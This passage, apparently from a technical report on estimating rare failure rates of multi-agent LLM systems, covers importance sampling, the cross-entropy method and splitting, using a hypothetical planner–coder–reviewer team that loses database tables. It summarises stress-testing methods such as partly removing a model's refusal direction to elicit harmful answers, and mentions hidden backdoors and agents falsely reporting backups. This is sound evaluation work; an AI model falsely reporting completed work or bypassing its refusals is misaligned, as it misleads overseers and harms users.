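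### Small errors in log-probabilities

Importance sampling needs to know how much more or less probable a trajectory is under the original system than under a modified one. The logarithm of this ratio, the log-weight, is a sum over tokens:

log-weight = Σ_t [log P_original(token t) − log P_modified(token t)]

Each token's probability depends on all the text before it. The differences are summed, so their errors add up too. Suppose the testers modify the planner and the coder, which together write about 20,000 tokens per rollout.

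| Error in each token's difference | Error in the log-weight | Error in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.01 × √20,000 ≈ 1.4 | typically a factor of 4 |
| Constant, 0.001 | 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 | a factor of about 485 million |

The constant error is a tenth the size of the random one, but it never cancels, whereas the random errors partly cancel within a rollout. The random errors still bias the average weight upward, because a weight that is four times too large adds more to the average than one that is four times too small takes away. If the errors in the log-weight are normally distributed, the average weight comes out 2.7 times too high, however many rollouts the testers run.

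Errors this large are realistic. Thinking Machines Lab compared the probabilities that a text-generation program and a training program assigned to the same tokens. The KL divergence between them, the average gap in log-probability, stayed at around 0.001. If that figure is per token, the gap adds up to an average of 20 over 20,000 tokens, as in the table's second row.

Two programs can assign different log-probabilities to the same text even when they use the same weights. A model generates text one token at a time, but software that scores a finished text processes many tokens at once, so it groups the sums differently. Xin and colleagues found that a standard training program exactly reproduced only 1.0% to 47.7% of the generating program's log-probabilities. When both programs used the same batch-invariant kernels and settings, all the log-probabilities matched.

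Testers without such kernels can still reduce these errors. They can save the modified system's log-probabilities when it generates the text instead of recomputing them later. They can also leave out every token that both systems generate in the same way, because its true contribution is zero. If the systems generate only ten of the coder's turns differently, the sum has 2,500 terms instead of 20,000. The random error in the table then falls to 0.5 and the constant error to 2.5, which still puts the likelihood ratio off by a factor of 12.

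### Should evaluations be deterministic?

Thinking Machines Lab treats nondeterminism as a bug. Its engineers reject as "defeatism" the attitude that a little more randomness does no harm in systems that are already random. If identical runs give identical results, an engineer can trace a fault to its cause and another laboratory can check a published result exactly. Noise can also hide real errors, because a tester who expects results to vary may dismiss the first signs of a serving bug.

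Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, argue against deterministic inference. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over outputs, and that reducing it to one standard output per prompt hides ways it can fail. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the researchers reworded or reordered the prompts. Dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers took many samples and varied the prompts. They also warn that determinism helps attackers, because an exploit that works once will work every time.

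One proposal is to judge systems by weaker standards than bitwise determinism, which requires output to be identical down to the last bit. One such standard is distributional reproducibility, where repeated tests produce the same outputs at the same frequencies. Another is semantic stability, where the wording may vary but the meaning and safety of the result stay the same.

Distributional reproducibility is the standard that matters for estimating a rare failure rate. But most objections to determinism are really objections to testing each prompt once at temperature 0, which batch-invariant kernels don't require. With these kernels, the database testers could use 30,000 different seeds at temperature 1 and get 30,000 different rollouts. They could repeat any of these rollouts if the tools' responses and the order of messages were also fixed. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism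 extremely valuable for debugging and some scientific audits.

Cost is a stronger objection. If the company ran its own models and deterministic serving made every rollout 34% more expensive, $60,000 would pay for about 22,300 rollouts instead of 29,956. Even a test with no failures would then give an upper bound on p of 1.3 in 10,000, above the owner's limit. The deterministic system would also differ slightly from the one in real use. It therefore seems best to count failures on the ordinary servers and, if the model's weights are available, investigate them on a deterministic copy.

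### Reproducing a rate and keeping records

Reproducing a run means getting the same trajectory again, while reproducing a rate means repeating the test with fresh randomness and getting a compatible estimate. For rare failures, a wide range of estimates is compatible. If one laboratory sees 10 failures in 100,000 rollouts, a second could see anywhere from 3 to 22 in its own 100,000 without significant evidence that the rates differ.

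If the second laboratory reran the first one's seeds on an exact copy of the system, it would see the same ten failures. This would confirm that the first laboratory reported its results correctly, but the two tests together would still contain only 100,000 independent rollouts.

The specification that Karvonen and colleagues use to check a server covers the model's weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the seed. A multi-agent test needs a longer record:

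- **Model:** the exact version, the date and time of each request, and any fingerprint that the vendor returns.
- **Server:** the software version, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch size or load if the testers can see it.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, any limits on which tokens the software may choose, and the seed of every request.
- **Text:** each prompt exactly as sent, and the output as token numbers with their log-probabilities. Words alone aren't enough, because different sequences of tokens can spell the same text.
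- **Environment:** every tool response, the order and time of all messages, and copies of the database from before and after the rollout.
- **Judge:** its version, its instructions and its verdict, so that someone else can recount the failures.

Vendors' services hide much of this, including the hardware and the batch. The database testers can partly make up for that by rerunning a fixed set of scenarios each day of the test and comparing the rate of near misses from day to day. If the rate jumps halfway through, they should treat the jump like an announced change of model, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

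## Importance sampling

At the owner's limit, direct sampling costs about $20,000 per observed failure. With importance sampling, the testers instead run a modified system that fails more often, called the proposal. They multiply each failure by an importance weight that corrects for the modification.

At temperature 1, the coding agent that chose between "archived", "kept" and "dropped" writes "dropped" about once in 3,400 draws, so 10,000 draws contain about three failures and the estimated rate has a relative error of 58%. At temperature 2, it writes "dropped" about once in 76 draws, or 132 times in 10,000. That is about 45 times as often, so each failure gets a weight of about 1/45 (0.0224). The estimate is 132 × 0.0224 / 10,000, which is again about 1 in 3,400, but its relative error is only 9%.

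### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let P(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the original system and Q(τ) its probability under the proposal. The importance weight is W(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ). After n rollouts of the proposal, the estimated failure rate is

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i W(τ_i) F(τ_i)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because Q cancels:

Σ_τ Q(τ) × (P(τ)/Q(τ)) × F(τ) = Σ_τ P(τ) F(τ) = p

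Importance sampling works only if the proposal can produce every failure that the original system can. Some software samples only from the few most likely tokens. A proposal that does this may give some failures zero probability, and the estimate then omits them no matter how many rollouts the testers run.

The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (Σ_τ P(τ)² F(τ)/Q(τ) − p²)

The estimator's variance is zero if Q(τ) = P(τ)F(τ)/p, which is the original system's distribution conditioned on failure. Under this ideal proposal, every rollout fails and has weight p, so a single rollout gives the exact answer. Nobody can build it, because its definition contains the unknown p, but a good proposal approximates it by failing often and producing failures in the same proportions as the original system.

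Yang and colleagues split the variance along these lines. If the proposal fails in a share r of its rollouts, then

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here D is the variance of the failing rollouts' weights after each is divided by their mean. Raising r reduces both terms, but a proposal that raises r by favouring a few kinds of failure can increase D enough to outweigh the benefit.

Suppose the database team can lose a table in two ways. In 8 of 100,000 rollouts the coder skips the backup check, and in 2 of 100,000 it deletes the wrong table. The table below compares two proposals under which the team fails 10% of the time, assuming failures of the same kind have the same weight.

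| | Original system | Even proposal | Uneven proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the check | 0.008% | 8% (weight 0.001) | 9.9% (weight 0.0008) |
| Deletes the wrong table | 0.002% | 2% (weight 0.001) | 0.1% (weight 0.02) |
| Relative error after 1,000 rollouts | 316% | 9.5% | 21% |

Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million rollouts to match the precision of 1,000 rollouts from the even proposal. With the uneven proposal, one wrong-table failure adds as much to the estimate as 25 skipped checks. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 rollouts from the uneven proposal contain no wrong-table failures, in which case the estimate is about a fifth too low.

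### Choosing a proposal with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a family of proposals Q_φ, where φ stands for the adjustable settings, for the one closest to the ideal. It measures closeness by the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to Q_φ. Minimising this is the same as maximising Σ_τ P(τ)F(τ) log Q_φ(τ), which the testers can estimate from rollouts of any proposal they already have:

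choose φ to maximise (1/n) Σ_i W(τ_i) F(τ_i) log Q_φ(τ_i)

In effect, they fit the proposal's settings to the failures seen so far, counting each failure in proportion to its importance weight. They then sample from the new proposal and repeat.

If a setting is the share of jobs with some feature, the new share is the total weight of the failures with that feature divided by the total weight of all failures. Suppose 10% of database jobs start while a backup is pending. Real failures are too rare to guide the first round, so the testers use near misses. They run 1,000 ordinary rollouts and see 20 near misses, 16 of them in jobs with a pending backup. The new share of such jobs is 16/20, or 80%.

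In the next 1,000 rollouts, the 800 jobs with a pending backup produce about 128 near misses. Each has a weight of 0.1/0.8, for a weighted total of 16. The other 200 jobs produce 0.9 near misses on average, each with a weight of 0.9/0.2, for a weighted total of about 4. The testers therefore keep the share of jobs with a pending backup at 80%. Without weights, they would raise it to 99%.

Even with weights, those 200 jobs have a 41% chance of producing no near misses. The share would then jump to 100%, and the other jobs would never appear again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, guard against this by moving the shares only a tenth of the way to their new values in each of ten rounds, and by drawing some of the inputs in the final proposal from the original distribution.

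### Weights in a team of agents

A multi-agent trajectory's probability is a product of two kinds of terms:

P(τ | s) = Π P(each agent's token | that agent's context) × Π P(each environment response | everything so far)

If the testers modify only the coder, every other term is the same in P and Q and cancels. What remains is

W(τ) = Π over the coder's tokens of P_original(token | context) / P_modified(token | context)

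The planner's and reviewer's terms cancel even though these agents may write different text under the two systems. A careless coder changes the messages the reviewer reads, but the reviewer's probabilities given those messages are the same under both systems. The testers therefore don't need to know the probability of a tool's response or of anything an unmodified agent writes. Angell and colleagues sketched the same cancellation for a conversation between a model and a simulated user but didn't test it.

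The environment's terms cancel only if the modification doesn't change the environment's behavior. If the modified coder runs on a slower server, its delete command may arrive after the reviewer's objection rather than before. The probability of that order of events then differs between the original and modified systems, and the weight is wrong unless the testers account for that difference.

### How the weights spread

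The log-weight is a sum over the modified turns, so its variance can grow with each one. Suppose each modified turn adds 0.05 to the variance among failing rollouts, so a typical turn raises or lowers the weight by a factor of about 1.25. If the turns' contributions are uncorrelated, k modified turns give the log-weight a variance of v = 0.05k.

The log weight is a sum of many small contributions, so it is roughly normal, with variance v. The weight is therefore roughly lognormal, and its relative variance D is e^v − 1. The effective sample size of the failures is their number divided by 1 + D, so the effective share is e^(−v). The table assumes that 10% of rollouts from the proposal fail, whichever turns the testers modify.

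| Modified turns | v | Effective share of failing rollouts | Rollouts for a 10% relative error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns of one agent | 0.25 | 78% | about 1,200 | $2,400 |
| all 40 turns of one agent | 2 | 13.5% | about 7,300 | $15,000 |
| all 80 turns of two agents | 4 | 1.8% | about 54,500 | $109,000 |
| all 120 turns of three agents | 6 | 0.25% | about 403,000 | $807,000 |

At the owner's limit, direct sampling needs a million rollouts for the same precision. Importance sampling would need just as many with about 138 modified turns. It would need that many with fewer modified turns if the turns' contributions were positively correlated, as they might be when a single careless instruction affects the coder from start to finish.

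A small test of a proposal is also likely to mislead when the weights are widely spread. When v is 6, half of the true failure rate comes from the 0.7% of failures with the largest weights. A test of 1,000 rollouts with 100 failures has a 49% chance of including none of these high-weight failures, in which case the estimate averages about half the true rate.

One remedy is to use the modified model for only a few turns. Angell and colleagues do this within a single answer, drawing the first tokens from an unsafe version of the model and the rest from the original. Each token after the switch has the same probability under this sampling scheme as under the original model, so it leaves the weight unchanged. The database testers could use the modified coder only when its context contains a request to delete a table. Such a rule is valid as long as it depends only on what has already happened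 in the rollout.

Modifying only one agent also limits the spread, but it can be a poor choice when a failure requires several lapses. Suppose again that the team loses a table only if all three agents lapse, each with a probability of 2%, and that modifying an agent raises its lapse rate to 50%.

| Modification | Share of rollouts that fail | Rollouts for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 in a million | 12.5 million |
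| All turns of one agent | 1 in 5,000 | 3.7 million |
| All turns of all three agents | 1 in 8 | 323,000 |
| 5 turns of each agent | 1 in 8 | 1,600 |

The number of modified turns can matter more than the number of modified agents. However, testers have to know which turns are decisive, and if they choose the wrong ones they may miss failures that start elsewhere. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead describes a method related to splitting, which generates all text with the original model and shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare event.

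### What access the weights require

To compute a weight, the testers need the probability of each token a modified agent wrote, under both the original agent and the modified one. If they modified the agent by changing its prompt, they have to score its text as if it had received the original prompt. A service that returns log-probabilities only for text it has just generated gives the probabilities under the modified agent but not under the original. The scored text must also include any reasoning the model produced before its answer, and some vendors hide that reasoning.

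Angell and colleagues change a model's internal activity and Yang and colleagues change its weights, so both methods require access to the weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that later work could build proposal distributions with less access, by supplying the start of an answer and reading the probabilities of what follows.

Testers may have more access to some models in a team than to others. If the database company runs the coder on its own hardware but uses a vendor's models for the planner and reviewer, the testers can modify the coder and leave the others alone. This is convenient, but which failures become more common in the test may then depend on which models the testers can modify. Small errors in the log-probabilities also accumulate over tokens, which is another reason to modify few turns.

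### Sampling over inputs

Testers don't need token probabilities if they change only which scenarios they run. If a scenario makes up a share w(s) of normal use and u(s) of the test, each of its failures gets the weight w(s)/u(s). Because the agents are unmodified, the weights don't become more variable as rollouts get longer, and the method works with closed models.

Research on rare outputs of language models began with random inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used small models with one, two or four layers that always chose the most probable token. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often the model's next token would be a particular target token. For each distribution and model, they picked 256 targets with probabilities between 1 in a billion and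 1 in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model calls.

One of the two importance sampling methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. Both beat direct sampling and two methods that extrapolate from the model's scores or internal activity. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

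However, this ranking depended on a correction that testers couldn't make in practice. When a method finds no input that triggers the target, its estimate is zero, and Wu and Hilton's scoring formula is undefined. They therefore used the true probabilities of other targets to fit a curve that corrected each method's raw estimates.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison in 2026 with a score that stays finite when a method's estimate is zero. Both importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, a splitting method beat both on the one-layer and four-layer models. When it penalised underestimates more heavily, the splitting method lost to an extrapolation method that tends to overestimate. A safety team that mainly wants to avoid underestimating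 risk may therefore prefer a different method from a team that wants the smallest typical error.

The probability of an output can be easy to calculate even when an input that produces it is almost impossible to find. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, so importance sampling gives an estimate of zero, but the probability is easy to calculate if the hash is treated as random. A backdoor in an agent that opens only for a secret password would be similarly hard to find by searching for failures.

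Kim and colleagues tested more capable models on nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. They counted a failure when the majority vote over several answers to the same problem was wrong. Failures were often concentrated in versions that shared one detail. On a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

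The cross-entropy method found such details and then sampled them more often. This reduced the number of problems needed for a given precision by a factor of 156 in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Most reductions were more than twofold, but in some cases there was almost no reduction because the failures were spread widely over the inputs. A new test would probably show smaller reductions, since the researchers chose the best sample sizes after comparing many. Majority voting also removes much of the random variation in answers, so Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well on single answers.

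The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, but most of the measured failure rates were well above 1 in 100,000. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 0.061%. Ordinary accuracy scores for both models would round to 99.9% or 100%.

The database testers could use the same approach. In the earlier example, one scenario in a thousand fails 10% of the time and the others never fail. If the testers drew half of their rollouts from the dangerous scenario and gave each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5, they would need 1,900 rollouts for a relative error of 10%, which would cost $3,800 instead of $2 million. But this calculation assumes that the scenario's share of normal use is known, and the company's log leaves it very uncertain.

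Kim and colleagues aim to sample each input in proportion to its share of normal use multiplied by its failure rate. This minimizes the variance of the estimate if each input either always causes a failure or never does. If failures are partly random, the variance is smallest when testers use the square root of the failure rate instead, which assigns more of the samples to inputs with low failure rates.

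### Sampling over outputs

Angell and colleagues held each request fixed and modified the model. They compared its average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model more likely to give harmful answers. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose how much of the direction to remove, when to switch back to the original model, and how much to blend the two models' token probabilities.

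With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough for some probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for two other behaviours, flattering users and inventing facts.

The evidence is much weaker for smaller probabilities. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison every request that drew no harmful answer in the 10,000 direct samples. They report a probability of 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which is too small to check by direct sampling. If the unsafe version's answers differ in style from the original's rare harmful answers, the true probability could be much higher.

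Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could check. In most of their tests, the event was that a particular token appeared in a continuation of "Once upon a time" by GPT-2 Small or the larger Gemma-2. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns that token a probability, even if it draws a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an accurate reference value, even for events as rare as 1 in a billion.

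Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and the training program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. For ten events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the trained copies needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method was about 950 times more efficient.

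The search method made a large difference. Proposals that Yang and colleagues built with the cross-entropy method gave no measurable advantage over direct sampling on these 50-token texts. Using importance weights in the search didn't help, because the proposals either didn't raise the event's frequency enough or concentrated on a few trajectories.

For events near the owner's limit, training took more computation than it saved. One event required GPT-2 to write "the", "was" and "people" in that order within ten tokens, which happens in about 1 in 10,000 texts. The trained copy needed 256 samples instead of 29,000, but the method took more than twice as much computation overall as direct sampling. For a similar event with a probability of about 1 in 800,000, it took 1/35 as much computation as direct sampling.

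Training each copy for the single-token events took 38,400 trajectories. If a database proposal needed as many full rollouts, training alone would cost $77,000, more than the $60,000 zero-failure test.

All these studies tested single models, and no published study appears to have applied importance sampling to a team of agents. The longest texts in Yang and colleagues' experiments were a fifth as long as one turn of the database team. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports that an extrapolation method did better than importance sampling at the simpler task of identifying which harmful requests the model Qwen 3 4B ever answers.

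### Failures that the proposal never visits

Suppose the database team fails in 10 of every 100,000 rollouts. In 2 of those failures the coder skips the backup check, and in the other 8 the planner reports a backup that doesn't exist. The testers modify only the coder, so that it skips the check and loses a table in 10% of rollouts. False backup reports remain as rare as before because the planner hasn't changed.

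A test of 1,000 rollouts then has a 92% chance of containing no failure caused by a false report. In that case, the testers see about 100 skipped checks and estimate the failure rate at 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true rate. If one false-report failure occurs, its weight is about 1, and the estimate is about 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. The estimator is unbiased because these errors cancel over many tests, but the company will probably run only one test.

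The usual diagnostics look excellent in the 92% of tests that miss the problem:

| Diagnostic | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Number of failures observed | about 100 |
| Relative error calculated from the observed weights | 9.5% |
| Effective share of the observed failures | close to 100% if the weights are even |
| Average weight of all rollouts, which should be 1 | too low by only 0.00008 |

These checks are still worth running. A low effective share, or a single rollout that supplies much of the estimate, shows that the estimate is unreliable. An average weight far from 1 can reveal errors in the log-probabilities. But good results can't show that the proposal covers every kind of failure. Yang and colleagues point out that unsampled failures can make the true variance arbitrarily large even when the observed weights look similar.

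The signal that guides the search for a proposal can create the same blind spot. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A proposal trained to write delete commands would produce many harmless attempts, which only waste samples. A signal that omits one route to the failure is worse, because the penalty on uneven weights can't restore a route that the search never favoured.

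The database testers have better ways to look for a missing kind of failure. They can collect failures from incidents, red teaming or earlier tests and calculate each one's weight under the proposal. If a false-report failure had a weight of 1 while skipped checks had weights of 0.0002, the testers would see at once that the proposal had missed false reports. They can also build a second proposal that modifies the planner and compare the two estimates. A large disagreement shows that at least one proposal is missing something, although agreement doesn't prove that both are complete.

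Near misses provide another check on the proposal. If most near misses in ordinary rollouts start with the planner, but nearly all the weighted near misses from the proposal start with the coder, the proposal probably undersamples planner failures too. The testers could then sort failures by the agent that first went wrong, estimate each group's rate with its own proposal, and add the rates.

Mixing in the original system limits the damage from a bad proposal. Before each rollout, the testers use the original system with probability λ and the modified one otherwise, and calculate the weight as

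W(τ) = P(τ) / (λP(τ) + (1 − λ)Q(τ))

The importance weight cannot exceed 1/λ, so n mixed rollouts give an estimate at least as precise as λn rollouts of direct sampling. Kim and colleagues used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models' probabilities at every token, which gives a much weaker guarantee because the limit of 1/λ applies to each token and these limits multiply over the whole text.

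Even a mixture needs many rollouts to rule out a kind of failure that never appeared. If the testers know nothing about how often the modified system produces that kind, only the ordinary rollouts count as evidence that it is rare. With λ = 0.5, only half the rollouts are ordinary, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 rollouts, twice as many as the plain zero-failure test. Importance sampling can therefore support approval with fewer rollouts than that test only if the testers have other reasons to think that the modified system makes every important kind of failure more common.

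Rejecting a system takes less evidence than approving one, because failures that the proposal misses can only add to the true rate. If a $2,000 test finds many skipped checks with similar weights, and the estimated rate from them is 3 in 10,000, the team is over the owner's limit whatever the planner does.

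## Splitting and subset simulation

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts can be the end of a sequence of steps that are each fairly common. For the database team, the sequence might look like this:

| Step | What has happened so far | Share of all rollouts | Share of rollouts at the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A table without a finished backup is on the list for deletion | 1 in 10 | 10% |
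| 2 | An agent reports that the backup is finished | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 3 | The coder sends a command to delete the table | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | The reviewer lets the command run, and the table is gone | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

Splitting measures each step separately and multiplies the results. If every failure passes through levels 1 to m, then

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | level m)

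Testers estimate the first factor with ordinary rollouts, and each later factor by starting new rollouts from the points where earlier ones reached the previous level. Because the agents are not modified, testers don't need importance weights or token probabilities. Splitting therefore works even with models available only through a hosted service, as long as testers can save and restore everything around the model.

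### The algorithm

Testers first need a severity score, a number that says how close a rollout is to the failure, which a program can calculate after every turn. Then they proceed as follows:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary rollouts, and save the state of the whole system whenever a rollout's score reaches a new high.
2. Rank the rollouts by the highest score each one reached. The lowest score among the top 100 becomes the first level.
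3. For each of the top 100, restore the state in which it first reached that level, and run ten continuations with fresh randomness. This gives 1,000 rollouts that have all reached the level.
4. Rank these in the same way to find the next level, and repeat until at least a tenth of the rollouts in a round fail.
5. Multiply 0.1 for every completed level by the share of failures in the last round.

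If three levels are complete and 120 of the 1,000 rollouts in the fourth round fail, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.12, or 1.2 in 10,000.

Testers must restart a rollout from the point where it first reached the level. Restarting from its highest score instead would make the estimate too high, because it would keep any chance movement toward failure that came after that point.

Tied scores can also bias the estimate. If 150 of 1,000 rollouts reach step 1 and none gets further, keeping only 100 of them and multiplying by 0.1 makes that factor a third too small. Keeping all 150 and multiplying by 0.15 avoids the error. Eshra and colleagues don't correct for ties, which they acknowledge can bias their estimates.

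*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes this adaptive version from fixed-level splitting, in which testers choose the levels beforehand. Choosing levels from the same rollouts used to measure them causes a small bias. Fixing the levels in a pilot run avoids this bias.

### How many rollouts splitting saves

If the N rollouts within each level are independent, the squared relative errors of the factors add up:

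(relative error)² ≈ Σ_k (1 − p_k) / (N p_k)

Here p_k is the probability of reaching level k from the level before. For four levels with p_k = 0.1 and 1,000 rollouts each, the squared relative error is 4 × 0.9/100 = 0.036, so the relative error is about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 rollouts to be equally precise, which would cost $560,000.

The 4,000 rollouts cost at most $8,000. They would cost less in practice, because a continuation runs only the remaining turns. If rollouts typically reach the three intermediate levels after 30, 60 and 90 turns, the total is about $5,000.

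The saving in rollouts grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds only one round. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, six rounds would give a relative error of 23%, while direct sampling would need about 18.5 million rollouts for the same precision.

### Copies that are too alike

Ten continuations of the same rollout are correlated because they share its scenario, its database and everything the agents wrote before the restart. If r is the intraclass correlation among continuations of one parent rollout, the variance of an estimate from groups of ten is 1 + 9r times what it would be if they were independent. This factor is called the design effect. With r = 0.3, the last three levels each contribute 3.7 times as much to the squared error, and the relative error rises from 19% to 33%. The real error would be larger still, because parents in the later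 rounds often share a parent themselves.

Yang and colleagues saw the extreme form of this problem when they tried a related method on GPT-2. Their program periodically looked a few tokens ahead, copied the partial texts that seemed most likely to lead to a target word, and dropped the others. For ten events with probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average only 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. Repeated copying had left most of the texts with the same few beginnings.

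Testers can check for this by tracing the failures in the last round back to the first. If 120 failures all descend from two of the original 1,000 rollouts, they give little more information about p than two independent observations would. A more reliable check is to repeat the whole procedure several times from new rollouts and see how much the estimates vary.

### Two cars and one lane

Engineers already use splitting for systems of interacting agents. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies it to two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road that both decide to move into the same gap in the middle lane. One car can detect the other's intention, calculate the time to a collision, and either continue or return to its own lane. The simulation adds random disturbances to the cars'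 motion.

The researchers define a series of nested regions that lead towards a collision. They run many copies of the traffic situation until each copy reaches the next region or time runs out. The share that reach it is one factor in the product. If 300 of 1,000 copies reach it, the program replaces each of them with three copies and adds one more copy of 100 chosen at random, which restores the total to 1,000.

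Each copy contains both cars because one car's next move depends on the information it has about the other. Restoring one car and restarting the other would produce a situation that might never occur on a real road. For the same reason, a copy of a planner and a coder that have been exchanging messages for 60 turns needs to contain both agents.

### Saving the state of a team

A traffic simulator keeps its whole state in one program, but the state of the database team is scattered over several. A snapshot has to include:

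- the full context of every agent, including any hidden reasoning that the vendor's service carries over between turns
- the scaffolding's memory, counters and timers
- messages that one agent has sent and another hasn't yet read
- all files, the database and its backups
- the state of outside services, such as a backup provider's list of finished jobs

Snapshots are simplest to take between turns, when no command is running. Each of the ten copies needs its own database and backup storage. If the copies shared storage, a backup from one copy could restore a table in another, and the estimated failure rate would be too low. Some outside services can't be copied, so testers have to simulate them.

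Each copy also needs new random numbers. If the software restores the token-sampling seed from the snapshot, all ten continuations may be identical. Noise on the model server is harmless, since splitting doesn't require any run to repeat exactly.

Restarting agents partway through a job is practical. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this with coding agents to find where a run went wrong. In one attempt to fix a bug in the web framework Django, restarting at step 7 gave an expected success rate of 0.62, compared with 0.12 at step 32.

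Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often use intermediate states written by hand, starting an agent from one at each milestone of a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) shows why multiplying the results can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose the database team's backup tool is broken in 1% of rollouts. In those rollouts the planner always makes a false report and the coder always acts on it, and in all others neither happens. Separate tests from freshly prepared states would find a 1% rate for each step, giving a product of 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100. Splitting avoids this error because the snapshot of every rollout that reaches the false report includes the broken backup tool.

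### Choosing a severity score

The steps in the table at the start of this section give the database team a usable score from 0 to 4. A program can check three of the steps against the deletion list, the command log and the database. Step 2 requires a judge to compare the agents' messages with the real state of the backups. A finer score would also count how many unprotected tables are on the deletion list and how many checks remain before the coder's command reaches the data.

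In theory, the best score is the probability that the rollout will eventually fail, given everything so far. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate this in practice. Before the first token, the score equals p, so computing it would require already knowing the failure rate we want to estimate. Using the definition of failure as the score doesn't help either, because every unfinished rollout would score zero.

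Testers could train a model to predict failure instead. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains one on unfinished runs of coding agents. The predictor learns from each run's final result and from progress measurements, which the researchers obtain by replaying the agent's commands and testing the half-finished code. It was trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B but also worked for three other models, including Gemini 3 Flash. Failed bug fixes are common, whereas 10,000 database rollouts at the owner's limit would supply only one failure to learn from. A predictor for lost tables would therefore have to learn mostly from near misses.

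A score that favours one kind of failure can cause the simulation to miss another. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) constructs an example with two ways to fail. Near the starting point, the score improves fastest in the direction of the less likely failure. The samples move that way, and by the second level there are often none left in the region that leads to the more likely failure.

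The true failure rate in this example is 3.19 in 100,000. With 1,000 samples per level, the standard method had a relative error of 192% over 10,000 repeated runs, whereas independent samples would have given less than 20%. A run used about 8,400 evaluations on average. Direct sampling with that many evaluations has a relative error of 193%, so the standard method was no more efficient than direct sampling here.

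Kanjilal and Bect's remedy is to divide the possibilities into groups and keep the best samples in each. This reduced the error to 87% when the groups separated the two ways to fail, but did not reduce it otherwise. The database testers could group rollouts by the agent that first departed from the plan and keep the top tenth of each group.

### Failures without warning signs

Splitting can't speed up the search for a failure if the score doesn't rise before it happens. Suppose that in 20 of every 100,000 rollouts, the coder mistypes a table name and immediately deletes the wrong table, with the score at 0 until the deletion. Failures that pass through all four steps occur in another 2 of every 100,000. The true failure rate is then 22 in 100,000, more than twice the owner's limit.

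The first 1,000 rollouts have an 82% chance of containing no typing mistake. Later rounds restart only from rollouts with an unprotected table on the deletion list, so they can find the mistake only in that tenth of cases. Most tests would therefore report a rate of about 2 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the true value and well within the limit. If one mistake turns up in the first round, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, making it almost five times too high.

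Only ordinary rollouts are good evidence about failures that come without warning, just as they are for a kind of failure that an importance sampling proposal misses. Splitting has only 1,000 ordinary rollouts, those in its first round. Showing that failures without warning are rarer than the owner's limit still takes 29,956 ordinary rollouts with no failures.

The company could instead change the system so that no deletion can happen without warning. For example, the delete command could first move a table to a holding area and remove it only after a separate confirmation several turns later. Every loss would then pass through a state that testers can see and restart from, unless the holding area is faulty.

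### Moving through inputs instead of time

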